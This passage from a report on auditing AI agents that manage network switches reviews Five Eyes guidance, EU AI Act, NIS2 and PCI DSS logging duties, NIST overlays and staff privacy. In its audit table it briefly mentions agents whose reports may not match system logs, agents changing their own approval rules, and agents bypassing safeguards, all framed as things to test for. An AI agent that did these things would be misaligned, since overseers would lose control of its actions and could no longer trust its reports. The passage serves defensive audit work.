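An auditor also needs an outside standard, because a company's own rules may be poor even if it follows them. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance of May 2026, written by six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, is a useful one. It groups the risks under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, the structure of connected systems, and accountability. Its recommendations cover an agent's design, development, deployment and daily operation.

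| Recommendation | What the auditor can check at the example site |
|---|---|
| Let designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval | Try to change the approval rules from the agent's account |
| Use several independent monitoring systems to compare the agent's reports with system logs | Turn off the trace for a test job and see whether the VLAN alarm still works |
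| Log changes to identities and privileges, and audit them regularly | Compare this quarter's permissions with last quarter's |
| Increase access and autonomy in phases, and reduce them after failures | Find the decision that let the agent edit trunk ports, and the evidence for it |
| Define who is accountable and who owns the risk | Ask the named owner what the agent can do |
| Test regularly whether the agent can bypass its safeguards | Read the last test report and check that somebody fixed the problems |
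| Have third parties review systems with high privileges | Find the date and findings of the last review |

The guidance contains few measurable targets. For example, it calls for comprehensive logs and regular audits but doesn't set a retention period or sample size. A company could therefore follow most of the guidance and still have alarms that fail, which is why the planted violations matter.

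### Should agents do only low-risk work?

In the guidance's introduction, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In the conclusion, they give milder advice, which is that organisations deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks".

The agencies mainly argue that nobody can yet verify these systems well. Security tools and standards for agents are immature, and current evaluations only partly reflect real conditions and can miss critical problems. The agencies conclude that companies should expect unexpected behaviour and value reversibility and containment above efficiency. The tests of network agents support this caution, since even the best configuration in Liu and colleagues' study submitted wrong work in 3.3% of runs. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive tasks. For example, an ordinary script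 could do most of the web-07 job.

However, the guidance doesn't define "low-risk", and the risk of a task depends on the controls around it. If the switch accepts only the `add` command for one port and reverses the change unless it is confirmed within five minutes, the likely worst case is a short outage for 15 virtual machines. If the agent uses a shared administrator account on every switch, the same task could disconnect all 300. The guidance also recommends human approval for resetting systems and deleting critical records, which suggests that the agencies expect some agents to handle more than low-risk work. A strict ban might also lead engineers to use unregistered agents, which are harder to monitor.

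The advice is a sensible default, and a company that departs from it should have to explain why. For each task, the company could write down the worst plausible outcome with the controls in place, and the auditor could then test those controls. On this basis, the example site can justify letting its agent add VLANs, but not letting it delete backups.

### Legal duties and retention periods

The Five Eyes guidance is voluntary. Which binding rules apply depends on the company's business and location.

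Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require the systems' providers and the organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection.

An agent that operates critical digital infrastructure, such as a large cloud service, is high-risk only if it meets several conditions. One, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, is that its provider intends it as a "safety component". The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk system. Systems that manage trouble tickets, predict network load or optimise a network are not high-risk.

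The example site's agent is much closer to the second group, so it is probably not high-risk. That could change if its provider also intended it to control fire alarms. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding human approval doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. Splitting the work among several linked agents doesn't either, because the Commission would assess them as a whole. These guidelines are a draft, so a company with a borderline case needs legal advice.

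National Law Review reports that an amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

Two other sets of rules may matter more for the example site because they apply whether or not an AI agent makes the changes. NIS2 is the EU's main cybersecurity directive, and Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets out detailed requirements under it for cloud, data-centre and managed service providers, among others. Where appropriate, these providers' logs must include administrators' activities, changes to critical configuration and backup files, the use of network equipment, and when logs are started and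 stopped. PCI DSS is a security standard that card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card payments. Its requirement 10 requires these businesses to keep logs, including of all actions by people with administrative access, and to review the most important logs daily.

| Rule | Who must comply | How long to keep logs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and users of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 | At least six months |
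| NIS2 Implementing Regulation | Cloud, data-centre and managed service providers, among others | A period the company sets in advance |
| PCI DSS, requirement 10 | Businesses that handle payment card data | 12 months, with the latest three immediately available |

Keeping device records and approvals for 12 months would meet both fixed minimums. The minimum set of network records takes up only about 4 gigabytes a year, so storage is not an obstacle. The full text of prompts is more sensitive, and the company can delete it sooner unless one of these rules covers it.

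### NIST's control overlays

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls. US federal agencies must use it, and many companies adopt it. An overlay selects and adapts controls from the catalogue for one type of system. NIST plans overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, and these could eventually give auditors a detailed checklist.

NIST has not yet published its two control overlays for AI agents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page last updated on 20 October 2026, still lists both as proposed use cases. The only outline on the page dates from January and covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts a value from past data. Until NIST publishes the agent overlays, auditors can use the general SP 800-53 catalogue, which already has controls for protecting, reviewing and retaining audit records.

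### Staff privacy

Records of an agent's work also document people's work. They include M. Osei's approvals, the commands `t.marsh` typed on sw-05, and the times each engineer answered an alarm. The company can't avoid recording employees' work by logging only the agent, because reconciliation has to cover every account.

In the EU, this is personal data. The company needs a lawful reason to collect it, must tell employees what it records and why, and may not keep it longer than the purpose requires. Some countries also give employee representatives a say. In Germany, a works council has a right of co-determination over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

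The company should state in writing that it uses security records for security and troubleshooting, and limit any other use to cases such as suspected fraud. The main temptation is to use them to judge staff. Suppose the auditor plants a faulty VLAN change on the approval screen and an engineer approves it. Naming the engineer in the report would make the team more careful for a while, but it would also give them a reason to resent the tests and hide real mistakes. Reporting that the team approved three of ten faulty changes is usually enough.

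Auditors don't need access to everything either. The searchable log can replace people's names with codes, and a separate, restricted list can link the codes to names. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each record with its own key, so a company can disclose the 25 sampled records without revealing the rest. The company should also log every search of the full records, including auditors' searches.
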